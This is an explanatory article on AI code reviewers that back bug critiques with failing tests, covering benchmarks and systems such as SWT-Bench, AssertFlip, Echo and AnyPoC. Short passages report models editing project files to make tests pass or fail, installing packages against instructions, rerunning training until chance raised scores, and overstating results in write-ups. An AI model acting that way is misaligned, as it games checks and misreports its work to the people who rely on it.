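# Failing tests as the output of automated bug-finding reviewers

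## What is a failing test, and why ask a reviewer for one?

Code review means reading a program, or a proposed change to one, to find mistakes. Programmers have long reviewed each other's code, and language models now do it too. *ANYPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) names GitHub's Copilot Code Review and Cursor's Bugbot as two widely used tools for this. A reviewer, human or machine, produces critiques, which are claims that a particular piece of code is defective, usually made in a paragraph of prose. The reviewer can also provide a failing test, which is a runnable check that fails on the current code and is offered as evidence for the critique. Researchers also call such a test a reproduction test, a proof of concept or a witness.

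### The parts of a test

Programmers keep a project's files and the history of changes to them in a repository. A repository usually holds tests as well as the program's own code. The smallest kind is the unit test, a few lines that call one piece of code, often a single function, with an input chosen in advance and check the result. The check is normally an assertion, a line that raises an error if the result differs from an expected value. A test passes if it runs to the end without an error, and any error makes it fail.

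*LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models write tests, divides a runnable test into a set-up, an input and an oracle. The set-up puts in place whatever the code needs to run, such as a database in a known state. The input may be a number, a click in a window or an entire program. The oracle determines whether the resulting behaviour is right. In a unit test it is usually the expected value in the assertion, though it can also be a rule that the code must raise an error on bad input, or that two runs must agree. Running the suspect code is not enough to obtain the oracle, because a run shows only what the code currently does. The reviewer needs another source for what it should do, such as the documentation, a user's complaint or their own understanding of the function's purpose.

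An issue is a written problem report that a user or developer files in a project's public list. A fix is the code change that removes the problem. Researchers who measure how well a system writes failing tests often use the fix that the project's own developers made, which is called the reference fix.

### One critique in two forms

Take a function from the training of a language model. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token the program computes a loss, a number that is high when the model predicted the token badly. Texts differ in length, so programmers fill the shorter ones up with meaningless padding tokens. A second list, the mask, has a 1 for every real token and a 0 for every padding token. The function should average the loss over the real tokens and ignore the padding:

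```python
def average_loss(losses, mask):
    return (losses * mask).sum() / len(losses)
```

Suppose the losses are [2, 4, 0, 0] and the mask is [1, 1, 0, 0]. The real tokens have losses 2 and 4, so the right answer is 3. The function divides their sum by four instead of two and returns 1.5, which is a believable loss. This is a silent fault, a defect that gives a wrong result without a crash or an error message. The function belongs to an experiment pipeline, the code that takes data through preparation, training and evaluation to a reported result.

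A reviewer might put the critique in prose:

> `average_loss` divides by the full sequence length instead of the number of real tokens, so the loss is too low whenever a text contains padding.

The same critique as a failing test looks like this:

```python
def test_average_loss_ignores_padding():
    losses = np.array([2.0, 4.0, 0.0, 0.0])
    mask = np.array([1, 1, 0, 0])
    assert average_loss(losses, mask) == 3.0
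```

The comment and the test are both correct and short, but the person who receives them has to do different work for each. To check the comment, a colleague has to open the function, find out which mask value stands for padding, and see that the padded positions add nothing to the sum but still count in the division. They also have to look at the code that calls the function, since a caller might rescale the result later. If they are still unsure, they would naturally make up a few numbers and run the function on them, which is more or less writing the test.

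The colleague runs the test and sees that the function returned 1.5 where the assertion requires 3. The colleague still has to check that the test calls the project's own function, that the inputs look like ones the pipeline would produce, and that 3 is the right answer.

### Failing before the fix and passing after it

A failure by itself is weak evidence, because tests fail for many reasons. Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *SWT-Bench*, a benchmark that asks models to turn issues into tests, count any error during the run as a failure, and note that faulty syntax in the test itself can cause one. Their criterion therefore needs two runs. Let *R* be the repository as it stands, *X* the reference fix and *R* ∘ *X* the repository with the fix applied. Running a test *s* gives either P (pass) or F (fail). The test reproduces the issue if

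exec(*s*, *R*) = F and exec(*s*, *R* ∘ *X*) = P.

Such a test is a fail-to-pass test. In the padding example, the fix is to divide by `mask.sum()`, the number of real tokens. Four tests of the function would then give the following results.

| Test | Present code | After the fix | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded input, expects 3 | fails (gets 1.5) | passes | fail-to-pass |
| Padded input, but misspells the function's name | fails | fails | fail-to-fail |
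| Losses [2, 4], no padding, expects 3 | passes | passes | pass-to-pass |
| Padded input, expects 1.5 | passes | fails | pass-to-fail |

The third test is sound but misses the defect. The fourth results from copying the expected value from the code's current output, a common way to write tests meant to keep behaviour from changing. When a system submits several tests for one issue, Mündler and colleagues require that at least one be fail-to-pass and that none fail once the fix is in.

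A project's existing tests seldom expose the bug. In SWT-Bench, the existing suites run an average of 70% of the lines that the fix will change, but they contain almost no fail-to-pass tests, meaning tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. They run the defective code without checking the behavior that is wrong.

A reviewer sees only the column for the present code, since nobody has written the fix yet. As Mündler and colleagues point out, a system without the fix can establish the failing half of the criterion but not the passing half. The first two rows of the table look the same in that column, so the reviewer has to use the error messages to tell them apart. One run stops at an assertion that found 1.5, and the other stops at an undefined name. Without a fix, the reviewer has to aim for a valid test, which only judgement can confirm. A valid test is a failing test that runs the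 real code under realistic conditions and fails because of the reported defect. A test that pastes in its own copy of `average_loss` and checks the copy is not valid, even if its failure looks convincing. Nor is a test that uses a mask of a shape the pipeline never makes.

### Why maintainers want something they can run

The reader of a prose critique has to reconstruct the evidence for it. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WITNESSGYM*, a benchmark for writing witnesses, note that a report can name both the kind of bug and its location and still lack a concrete input, the program state in which the fault appears, and an oracle that makes the failure visible. Working these out takes a few minutes in the padding example. The repositories in SWT-Bench average more than 1,500 files and 300,000 lines, and there a reader may have to trace a long chain of calls to learn whether the suspicious line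 can ever run with the harmful input. Zhao and colleagues describe model-written bug reports as hypotheses, and argue that having to verify them by hand limits how many bugs the method can find, however much computing power the reviewer has.

Fuzzing is an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of machine-made inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing campaigns can find tens of thousands of bugs with few false alarms, because a crash is itself evidence of a bug. But fuzzers can only explore code they manage to run, and they mostly notice failures that a general-purpose detector can catch. A model that reads code can examine more of the program and look for more kinds of bugs, but its reports come with weaker evidence. Asking it for a failing test is an attempt to strengthen that evidence while keeping the wider coverage.

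Maintainers of large projects have learned from experience to ask for much the same thing. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* asks anyone who could not produce a reproducer (something that triggers the fault on demand) to say so, because maintainers lose too much time to unverified reports. Tarreau (2026) warns in the patch *Documentation: security-bugs* that maintainers may ignore AI-assisted reports whose senders have not checked them.

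The browser maker Mozilla had a better experience. In *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* (March 2026), it wrote that AI-assisted reports had often burdened open-source projects with false positives. The reports from the AI company Anthropic came with minimal test cases, so Mozilla's security team could quickly verify and reproduce each issue, and engineers began landing fixes within hours. According to Anthropic, a Mozilla researcher looked at a few findings that Anthropic's staff had validated by hand, then encouraged them to send everything in bulk without validating each one first. Anthropic submitted 112 reports in all. The Firefox team later said that the minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches helped it trust the reports. Both accounts come from partners in a successful project, and neither gives a figure for the time saved.

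Many of the Firefox findings were also easier to accept than the padding test, because they were inputs that crashed the browser and everyone agrees that a browser should not crash (although Mozilla still had to decide which crashes mattered for security). The padding test shows a bug only if the number 3 is right. If the pipeline was meant to divide by the full length, say to give every text the same divisor, the test would fail in the same way and the critique would be wrong. Liang and colleagues give a similar example, in which a test of a sorting function checks for one particular order among equal items and so rejects valid code if no one ever required that order. Running a test shows what the code does, but the reader must still judge whether the expected result is right.

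A failing test spares the reader the tedious work of finding an input and tracing the code, but the reader still has to decide whether the test's expected result matches the intended behaviour. That is easy for `average_loss`. It is harder when the expected value comes from a long calculation, or when only the person who designed the experiment knows what the code was meant to do.

### Reported defects and suspected ones

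Writing a failing test can mean two tasks, and results from one do not carry over to the other. In the first, a user has reported a defect and the model has to reproduce it with a test. In the second, the model reads code, identifies a possible defect, and has to confirm it with a test.

A user who files an issue has normally seen something go wrong, and bug-reproduction benchmarks go further by guaranteeing that the defect exists. To build SWT-Bench, Mündler and colleagues started with about 90,000 proposed changes from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the changes that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that came with at least one fail-to-pass test, then dropped 311 whose fixes they could not evaluate reliably. Each of the 1,983 remaining cases therefore contains a real defect. For WITNESSGYM, Qi and colleagues planted bugs in working Java projects and kept only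 those that an existing test exposed. A system tested on either benchmark can safely assume that the defect exists, so its only difficulty is finding the input and the oracle.

A suspicion carries no such guarantee. When Zhao and colleagues ran a simple model-based bug reporter on 12 large systems, including Firefox, Chromium and SQLite, it produced over two thousand reports. From these, their test-writing system found 121 new bugs, of which developers confirmed 108. That is at best about one new bug for every seventeen reports. This figure may understate the base rate, which is the share of a reviewer's critiques that describe real defects before anyone writes a test, because some of the other reports may have described real bugs that the system failed to trigger or that developers already knew about. Still, it gives an idea of how many of a reviewer's reports can be wrong.

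A critique that alleges a defect the code doesn't have is a false report, and it can be hard to spot. One false report in the study concerned Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code. According to the report, a call that copied zero bytes from a null pointer (an address that points to nothing) broke the rules of the programming language Rust. The report's description of Wasmtime's code was entirely accurate, but the rule had changed between two versions of Rust's documentation, and the call was legal.

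A tool that confirms suspected bugs must therefore also be able to decline to produce a test. Zhao and colleagues define the task as a function that takes a system and a report and returns either a valid test or nothing. It returns nothing if the report is false, or if the report is true but the function could not build a test for it. They assume that a valid test implies a valid report, but that a valid report does not imply a valid test. An empty result therefore leaves the report unproven, not refuted. They also observe that earlier work on generating proofs of concept used datasets containing only true bugs, so a high score on those datasets does not show how the same tool would handle a false report.

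Experiment code mostly calls for the second task, because a silent fault like the one in `average_loss` causes no crash for a user to report. AI systems are also helping to write more of this code. After Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026, the Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026) reported that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work, though none of it fully autonomously. A month later, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a new training method. The models reran near-identical training runs until chance improved their scores and overstated the results in their write-ups, so the researchers had to check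 every result themselves.

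## How does a model turn a suspected defect into a failing test?

To turn a critique into a failing test, a model has to find the relevant code, make up an input and run the code on it. Each step takes longer in a large repository. A real bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites, illustrates the steps well, and *ReProAgent* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain its test-writing system.

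A Django site can show visitors a short message, for example after they save a form. Each message can carry extra tags, a piece of text that the page's template can inspect. If the site sends the visitor to another page, Django stores the message as plain text and rebuilds it later. A user reported that a message whose tags were an empty string came back with tags of `None`, Python's value for "nothing here". A template that searched the tags for a word then stopped with an error.

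### The steps

The model first locates the code by searching the repository for names and phrases from the report, reading the files it finds and following the calls between functions. Here the search leads to the line `if obj.extra_tags:` in the encoder, the code that turns messages into text. Python treats an empty string as false, so the encoder omits empty tags, and the decoder later substitutes the default, `None`. A reviewer that raised the critique itself already has the suspicious line, but it still has to find out how the rest of the program reaches it.

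Locating the faulty code helps a model write a failing test, but it is often not necessary. On SWT-Bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of SWT-Bench, the ReProAgent system wrote a fail-to-pass test for 85% of the issues where it had located the faulty code and for 61% of the others. Some of that gap may exist only because bugs that are easy to find are also easy to reproduce. A test can often trigger a bug through the functions that users call, even if its author is wrong about which line is at fault.

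The model then needs an input and a program state that reach the fault. Tags of "urgent" would survive the round trip, so the Django test needs an empty string. It also has to configure Django first, because the messages code won't load without settings. It also matters which part of the program the test calls. *Echo* (Fei, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that made Sphinx, a documentation generator, print `<MyEnum.ValueA: 10>` instead of the expected `MyEnum.ValueA`. The paper's system, also called Echo, skipped the slow documentation build and directly called the function that formats such values.

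For the Django bug, the report supplies the oracle, since the user complains that the empty string was not preserved. When nobody has written down the right value, a comparison can sometimes replace it. Zhao and colleagues give an example from Firefox, which compiles frequently used JavaScript into fast machine code. A bug made Firefox abandon that code whenever it had to negate a number that was written as text and too large for a 32-bit integer. The results were correct but slow. The test negated "2147483648" and "42" 200,000 times each, which took 165 and 5 milliseconds respectively. This difference reveals the bug even without a known correct time, because two nearly identical operations should not differ thirtyfold in speed.

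Writing the test is then fairly mechanical. The model usually reads neighbouring tests first, to copy the project's imports and conventions. A shortened version of the Django test looks like this:

```python
def test_empty_tags_survive_round_trip():
    message = Message(10, "Saved", extra_tags="")
    stored = MessageEncoder().encode(message)
    restored = MessageDecoder().decode(stored)
    assert restored.extra_tags == ""
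```

To run the new test, the model needs the right command. Benchmarks usually supply one, but real projects differ, so Echo has the model work out the command from the project's instructions and configuration files. In early trials, Fei and colleagues saw a model with free use of the command line edit project files to make the test pass or fail, or run the whole test suite and report an unrelated failure. They now instruct the model to run only the new test, edit nothing, and stop once the test has run. It still occasionally tries to install packages, against instructions.

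A run can end in three ways. If the test passes, either the input missed the fault or there is no fault. If the test breaks before it reaches the code, for example because of a missing import, the model has to repair it. If the test fails, the model has to compare the error with the critique. The Django test should fail at its last line because it finds `None` instead of an empty string. In *Issue2Test* (2025), the model keeps revising the test until it fails in a way that matches the issue.

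Many attempts to reproduce a bug with a test fail for mundane reasons. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) classifies 435 unsuccessful tests by cause. The largest groups were 120 tests with a faulty environment and 101 that misused a library. Another 65 ran operations unrelated to the bug, 58 had a wrong assertion and 35 had a wrong input. The researchers then picked 11 failures and added a sentence of advice to each issue. This fixed all three tests with wrong assertions, but only two of the six that misused a library. The advice about assertions specified what to check, so it supplied part of the oracle.

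After reading the failure, the model revises the test or stops. Most systems limit the number of attempts but differ in what they do at the limit. Echo returns its last test even if it failed Echo's own checks. This doesn't lower the score on a benchmark, because a wrong test scores the same as no test, but a reviewer that did the same would waste the time of whoever read the test.

### From fifty guesses to a loop

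*Large Language Models are Few-shot Testers* (Kang, Yoon and Yoo, 2022) introduced LIBRO, one of the earliest language-model systems for this task. LIBRO relied on Codex, an early OpenAI model that could write code but not run it, and could not revise the tests Codex wrote. Its prompt contained two bug reports with their tests, the new report, a request for an example that reproduces the problem, and the opening words of a Java test for Codex to continue. LIBRO collected 50 continuations for each report. One report described a mathematics library that treated two NaN values as equal, contrary to the standard for computer arithmetic. (NaN, "not a number", is the result of calculations such as zero divided by zero.) The report contained no code, but Codex wrote a test that required the comparison to return false.

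LIBRO then had to place each test among the project's existing ones. It chose the test class that shared the most vocabulary with the new test. If *T* is the set of tokens in the new test and *C* the set in an existing class, the score is

|*T* ∩ *C*| / |*T*|.

It added missing imports, ran the tests on the buggy code and kept those that compiled and failed. This filter was weak. Of the 750 bugs in the main benchmark, 570 had at least one failing test, but only 251 had one that reproduced the bug.

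LIBRO selected among its generated tests by grouping those that failed with the same error message, on the theory that tests which agree are more likely to reflect a correct reading of the report. If no group was large enough, it showed the developer nothing. Otherwise it preferred tests whose failure matched the behaviour in the report, then tests from large groups, then short tests. When LIBRO required more than one agreeing test, 63% of the bugs it accepted had a real reproduction among their tests. Requiring more than ten raised this to 84%, but LIBRO then discarded over half of the bugs it had reproduced. Agreement is imperfect evidence, because fifty tests sampled from the same prompt can all reflect the same misreading of the report.

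Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2025) replaced the batch of guesses with a loop in *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google*. When they adapted LIBRO to Google's code, many of its tests did not build, and LIBRO had no way to recover. In their own system, BRT Agent (for "bug reproduction test"), a Gemini model chooses one action at a time: open a file, search the code, edit a test, run tests, or finish. It describes each edit in English, and a second Gemini model, further trained on Google's code, writes the code. The agent may edit only test files, must run a test before finishing, and must stop after 25 steps.

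On 80 bugs from Google's issue tracker, the adapted LIBRO produced at least one test that ran and failed for 41% of the bugs, and BRT Agent did so for 85%. Only about a third of the bugs for which BRT Agent produced a failing test got one that also passed after the fix. Both systems received the files that developers had later repaired, so neither had to search much for the defect.

Researchers can also train a model specifically for this task. In *SWE-Tester*, Soni, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) collected 41,000 pairs of issues and developer-written tests from 2,600 repositories. They trained five open models on the shorter pairs, which raised the models' success rates by 4 to 10 percentage points.

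### Three ways to rule out a meaningless failure

A model that can repair a broken test in a loop may still accept a failure that has nothing to do with the bug. *AssertFlip* (Khatib, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) instead starts with a passing test, because a test can pass only if it runs. The system asks the model for a test that passes on the buggy code by asserting the wrong behaviour. For the padding function, such a test would assert that the loss is 1.5. If the test stops with an error, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to ten times. Once the test passes, the model changes as little as possible to make it fail, here replacing 1.5 with 3. A misspelt name or missing import is unlikely to explain that failure, since the same code has just run to the end. The system then uses a separate prompt to check the failure against the issue. If the test is rejected, the model makes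 a new plan instead of adjusting the old one.

AssertFlip needs only the issue, the likely location of the bug and a way to run tests, and it prevents failures caused by mistakes in the test itself. Filippelli and colleagues compared it with OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent that writes failing tests directly. When both used GPT-5-mini, 17% of AssertFlip's tests were unsuccessful, compared with 39% of OpenHands' tests. But AssertFlip produced only 263 tests to OpenHands' 464, and some of its advantage may come from producing no tests for the harder bugs. The method also doesn't help determine the new expected value, which is 3 in this example.

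Echo checks whether a test passes once the bug is fixed, which a reviewer normally can't do because no fix exists yet. A separate repair tool writes a candidate patch, and Echo runs the test on both the original and the patched code. A simple program then checks the two logs to see whether the test went from failing to passing. If it didn't, the model gets the logs and tries again, at most twice. This catches tests that would fail whether or not the bug was there. For example, the padding test would fail on both versions if it expected 4 instead of 3. Echo's success rate on SWT-Bench Verified was 66% with this check and the retries, compared with 59% without them.

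Echo's check needs a repair tool good enough to write a plausible fix, and it is only as reliable as the resulting patch. Of 278 tests that passed the check at the first attempt, 205 reproduced the issue. A sound test can also fail the check. In one Django case, the patched run failed because the command looked for a file in the wrong directory, and the model rightly left the test almost unchanged. A less visible weakness is that the model sees the candidate patch while it writes the test, so the test can repeat the patch's mistakes and pass because of them.

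ReProAgent works in four stages and uses no patch. The model ranks suspicious places in the code, writes a root-cause report, plans the test, and then writes it. In the report for the Django bug, the model traced the empty string through the encoder and decoder and listed the conditions that trigger the fault. The plan turns those conditions into a set-up, an input and an assertion. This is meant to prevent tests that miss the trigger or check the wrong thing. The system needs the issue, a map of the code's dependencies, and a safe environment where the model can experiment. When a test fails, the model reviews whether the test checks what the issue describes, whether the failure follows from the test's own logic, and whether the failure matches the reported symptoms.

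Zhang and colleagues measured what each part of the system contributes by removing it. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, the full system succeeded on 60% of SWT-Bench Verified. Removing the localisation, root-cause or planning stage lowered the success rate by two to four percentage points each. Removing both the feedback from test runs and the review lowered it to 23%. The loop of running and reviewing therefore mattered much more than the analysis beforehand, though the experiment doesn't show how much running and reviewing each contributed.

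AssertFlip, Echo and ReProAgent all assume that the report is true, so each could produce a clean failing test for a function that works as intended. For example, the padding critique would be false if the pipeline's designers meant to divide by the full length. AssertFlip could still write a test that passes with 1.5 and then change the expected value to 3. Echo could get a patch that divides by `mask.sum()`, and the test would fail before the patch and pass after it. ReProAgent's review could find that the report, the test and the failure all agree.

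### AnyPoC checks the claim as well as the test

Zhao and colleagues built AnyPoC to work from suspected defects, so it can return either a test or nothing. It divides the work among an analyser, a generator and a checker. Each of these agents is a model with its own instructions and access to search, an editor and a command line.

The analyser fact-checks the report before anyone writes a test. It works out the alleged cause, the alleged consequence and what evidence would demonstrate the bug. The false Wasmtime report described the code accurately, so reading the code alone could not show that the report was wrong. The analyser rejected it after looking up Rust's documentation on the web, where it found the change that had made the call legal. A test could not easily have settled this, because a run that showed no problem could have meant either that the call was legal or that the test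 was poor.

In the padding example, the analyser would look for documentation or calling code that shows which divisor the designers wanted. If nobody had written that down, it would have little to check the critique against.

Doing the analysis separately also saves effort by removing many false reports before the more demanding work of writing tests. The generator then receives a summary instead of long stretches of code and documentation, which would take up space in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

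The generator works in two phases. In the first, it writes and runs a test, studies the program with debugging tools, and revises the test until the bug appears. It then copies a minimal version into a separate folder. In the second phase, a new prompt tells it to run that final version again and save the logs. The rerun is useful because the researchers found that the generator sometimes finished without having run its test properly. In either phase, the generator may give up if it decides that the report is wrong or that it cannot build a test in its environment. It then gives a short explanation, and AnyPoC drops the report.

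The checker receives the report, the test and the saved logs, but none of the generator's reasoning. It first states what a successful run should show, such as a particular error or a difference between two outputs. It then copies the test into a fresh folder, runs it and looks for that result. It is instructed to rely on its own run over the generator's logs. In one case, the suspected defect was that the program cut a 64-bit number to 32 bits, which could cause an overflow. The checker chose an alarm from a detector for such errors as the expected result, ran the test under several settings, got no alarm and rejected the test. It also checks whether a real user or attacker could cause the failure through normal use, because a test can trigger a genuine error with settings that nobody would choose.

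Zhao and colleagues tried AnyPoC with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In their trial, AnyPoC rejected most false reports, while the same agents on their own rejected very few. On average the analyser made 72% of the rejections, the generator 21% and the checker 7%. The Codex version rejected more reports at the analysis stage, which made it cheaper, but it also rejected more true reports. The checker was not fully independent in this trial because it ran on the same model as the generator, so both could make the same mistake about what the program should do.

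AnyPoC also keeps a knowledge base of notes on how to build, run and debug each project. After every attempt, successful or not, an extracting agent reads what the generator did and records anything reusable. Without a filter, it tended to record details that applied to only one bug, so a second agent sends such notes back for revision. Later generators read the notes and rate them from −10 to 10, and the extracting agent can correct a note that turns out to be wrong. In a test on 96 true reports with the analyser switched off, AnyPoC wrote 65 valid tests with the knowledge base and 56 without it. For the bugs that both versions reproduced, using the notes cut the number of command-line operations by a third.

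## How often do models succeed when the defect is real?

In a comparison from September 2026, the best system wrote a working test for about two thirds of real issues across eight programming languages, and for about four fifths of the Python issues. In 2024, the best published rate was below one fifth. Most of these figures come from SWT-Bench or benchmarks that copy its method.

### How SWT-Bench scores a test

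SWE-bench, an older benchmark, gives a model a real GitHub issue and the code from before the repair. The model has to write a fix, which is graded using the developers' own tests. For SWT-Bench, Mündler and colleagues reversed this, so the model writes the tests and the developers' fix is used to grade them. Researchers mostly use two smaller sets of these issues, Lite and Verified. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) reports 276 usable issues in Lite and 433 in Verified, out of 500 that people had checked by hand for Verified.

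The main measure is the success rate, the share of issues with a fail-to-pass test and no test that fails after the fix. The other measure is change coverage, the share of the fix's lines that the new tests run. Let *L* be the set of lines that the fix removes or adds, leaving out any that cannot run, such as documentation. Then

Δ*C* = (number of lines in *L* that run more often with the new tests than without them) / |*L*|.

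A line that the fix rewrites counts twice, once in its old form and once in its new form.

Change coverage gives partial credit to a test that runs the right code but misses the bug. The fix for `average_loss` rewrites one line, which every test that calls the function runs. The test with losses [2, 4] and no padding would therefore get full change coverage, even though it doesn't reproduce the bug and passes both before and after the fix.

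The first success rates were low. When Mündler and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write a test in one go, using the standard format for code changes, it succeeded on 3.6% of the Lite issues, and more than half of its answers were too malformed to apply to the project. A more forgiving format raised the success rate to 9.4%. LIBRO, adapted to Python, reached 14.1%. SWE-agent, a coding agent built to fix bugs, reached 15.9%, and 18.5% when told to run its tests before submitting them.

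Fixing a bug and demonstrating it turned out to be fairly separate skills. SWE-agent wrote successful tests for 44 of the Lite issues and correct fixes for 50, but it did both for only seven, about as many as expected by chance. A reviewer that can't fix a defect may still be able to show that it exists.

### The leaderboard and the 84% figure

LogicStar's *Introducing the SWT-Bench Leaderboard!* (2024) introduced a public ranking in December 2024. LogicStar, which sells bug-fixing agents, developed the benchmark with ETH Zurich. As of March 2026, the best ordinary entry on the leaderboard for the Lite set was IBM's e-Otter++, at 52.5%. Mistral AI's DevstralTestGen scored 89.1%, but apparently in a separate class for systems that write stand-alone scripts instead of fitting tests into the project's test suite. The two scores are therefore not comparable, although writing stand-alone scripts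 would be no drawback in a reviewer, whose reader only needs something to run. The organisers ran the submitted tests themselves to verify the results.

The 84% that some papers cite for the Verified set comes from *SWT-Bench Verified* (September 2025), a short post by LogicStar, a vendor that helped create the benchmark. LogicStar says it combined several agents and models that refine a fix and its tests together, but it doesn't name the models or break down the result. The figure is plausible, since the previous record, by the OpenHands team, was 75.8%.

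TDD-Bench-Verified, a second benchmark built from SWE-bench's Python issues, differs from SWT-Bench in how it selects issues and which tests it runs. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) reports that models perform about equally well on both. The scores therefore probably don't depend much on the details of SWT-Bench's grading.

### Newer models and other languages

*Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent models. It applies the same method to 1,963 issues from 51 repositories in Python, Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. To limit cost, the comparison was run on only 340 of these issues, about forty per language, so a gap of a few points between two languages means little.

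The table compares three of their results with the best 2024 result, which comes from the Lite set of Python issues. The last column is the success rate divided by the share of issues with any failing test.

| System | Any failing test | Fail-to-pass test | Success | Success where any test failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with GPT-4 (2024) | 46% | 19% | 19% | 40% |
| OpenHands with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84% | 65% | 55% | 66% |
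| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 84% | 69% | 56% | 67% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 79% | 65% | 73% |

The last column is the most useful for judging a reviewer, because a reviewer has no fix to run its tests against. Every issue was genuine, but even with Claude Opus 5, about a quarter of the issues with a failing test did not count as successes.

The scoring counts some submissions as misses that a reader would accept. Catch2, a C++ testing framework, had a bug that kept certain unexpected errors from counting as test failures. The agent wrote four tests for it, and all four failed before the fix and passed after it. But Catch2 also has an existing test that runs many others together and compares their combined output with a saved copy. The four new tests changed that output, so that test failed and the whole submission scored zero.

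Other misses come from real mistakes in the oracle. A user of ripgrep, a search tool, reported that it printed too many lines when they combined a limit on matches with a request for surrounding lines. The agent's test triggered the bug, but it checked for a line number at the start of each line without turning line numbers on. After the fix, ripgrep printed the right three lines without numbers, so the test still failed.

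An issue can also leave out part of the set-up. A user of Day.js, a JavaScript date library, gave an exact timestamp and the expected text, "4 months ago". That text is right only if the current date is about four months after the timestamp, so the test has to fix the clock as well as load two plugins. In one run, an agent did this and got "Infinity years ago" from the buggy code. In other runs on the same issue, the agent submitted an empty file or no new test.

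Kusama and colleagues also found agents breaking tests that had worked. For Ponyc, a compiler for the programming language Pony, an agent wrote a correct test and then added a duplicate definition that stopped the whole file from compiling.

In the web framework Express, a user wanted errors from asynchronous functions to reach the error handler. The agent's first test worked, but the project's style checker rejected it. The agent then rewrote the function in a form that the developers' fix does not handle, so the new test failed both before and after the fix. Rerunning the test after every edit would not have caught this, because both versions fail without the fix.

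Success depended heavily on the software around the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 55% of issues in OpenHands, where it could run ordinary commands and react to the results, but on only 12% in a version of SWE-agent with a more structured interface. Running it in OpenHands cost less than two cents per issue, compared with $1.15 for Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.

Every combination of system and model scored higher on Python than its average across all languages. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 82.5% of the Python issues and 52.5% of the C++ ones, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 67.5% and 45%. Kusama and colleagues mention Python's larger share of training data as a possible reason. The C++ projects are also the largest in the set, averaging almost a million lines, so the gap may be due to project size rather than language.

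### Planted defects in WitnessGym

In WitnessGym, Qi and colleagues told each agent the type of bug and where it was. This is closer to the position of a reviewer, who starts with a suspicious piece of code and has to find a symptom, than to that of a model given a user's issue, which usually describes a symptom but not the code that causes it.

The researchers built 1,300 cases from six Java projects and ten types of bug. They recorded which functions each existing test ran, then had Claude Code plant a bug in one of those functions. They kept a case only if the test passed on the clean project and failed on the altered one. Claude Code then rewrote the surrounding code in one to ten steps, for example by adding helper functions, while the same test still exposed the bug. Finally, they removed the contents of that test, and the agent under evaluation had to write its own. The agent had three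 attempts of up to half an hour each.

In one case from the software framework Dubbo, Claude Code reversed a condition so that a lookup returned nothing when the table it searched had entries. A witness has to build a table with entries, look one up and assert that the result is the stored value.

On a random sample of 900 cases, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 had the highest average success rate of the six agents, at 68.9%. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 59.4%, and OpenCode with Qwen3-Coder was lowest at 18.2%. Qi and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5.4, which is older than the best models in Multi-SWT-Bench, so current models may well do better.

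Each average combines two conditions, one in which the agent received a list of the functions that the original test ran and one in which it did not. The list is similar to the trace a developer might have from a crash. Providing it raised success by only 2.2 to 4.7 percentage points. The list narrows the search, but the agent still has to choose the input, put the program in the right state and write the oracle.

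The number of functions on the list made a larger difference. Qi and colleagues measured this on 400 cases with reversed conditions like the one in Dubbo. With the list, Codex succeeded on 80% of cases where the original test ran at most 40 functions, and on 52% where it ran more than 120. All six agents showed the same decline. Rewriting more of the surrounding code also lowered success rates, with Codex falling from 80% after one step to 59% after ten. These results cover one type of bug, and the benchmark's 1,300 cases come from only 201 distinct lists of functions, so many cases share a list and are not fully independent.

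Bugs that crash the program were not always easier to expose than bugs that silently corrupt a result. With the list, Codex exposed 42 of 50 bugs in which a function used a missing value, which normally stops a Java program with an error. It exposed 39 of 50 in which a branch forgot to update a count, and 32 of 50 in which a loop stored items in valid but wrong positions. The last two kinds are silent, so the agent had to know the right count or order to write an assertion. It also knew what kind of mistake to look for, which makes writing the assertion much easier.

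Planted bugs might be unnaturally easy or hard, so the researchers checked whether two language models could tell them from real ones. Shown a planted and a historical bug side by side, the models picked the historical one 51.6% and 52.1% of the time, close to guessing. When the researchers added conspicuous oddities to the planted code, the models were right 92% and 84.5% of the time. This is evidence that the code changes are realistic, but not that the mix of bugs is, since a real project would not have these ten types in these proportions.

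Qi and colleagues count a test as a success if it compiles and exposes the planted bug when run, and if the agent has not changed the production code. Their stated rule does not include a second run on the project without the bug. Without that run, a test that fails because its expected value is wrong could be counted as a success, so the WitnessGym figures may be somewhat high compared with fail-to-pass scores.

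### What goes wrong in the unsuccessful tests

The causes of failure matter to a reviewer because some are much easier to notice than others. Filippelli and colleagues collected 994 tests that AssertFlip and OpenHands wrote for SWT-Bench Verified and sorted the 435 unsuccessful ones into three classes.

They called 258 of them mechanical failures. Some tests never ran properly, such as one for the astronomy library Astropy that stopped because the test runner did not recognise an option. Others misused a library, such as a Django test that tried to load data into a table it had never created. A test for the data library xarray had the right logic but expected two items in the opposite order.

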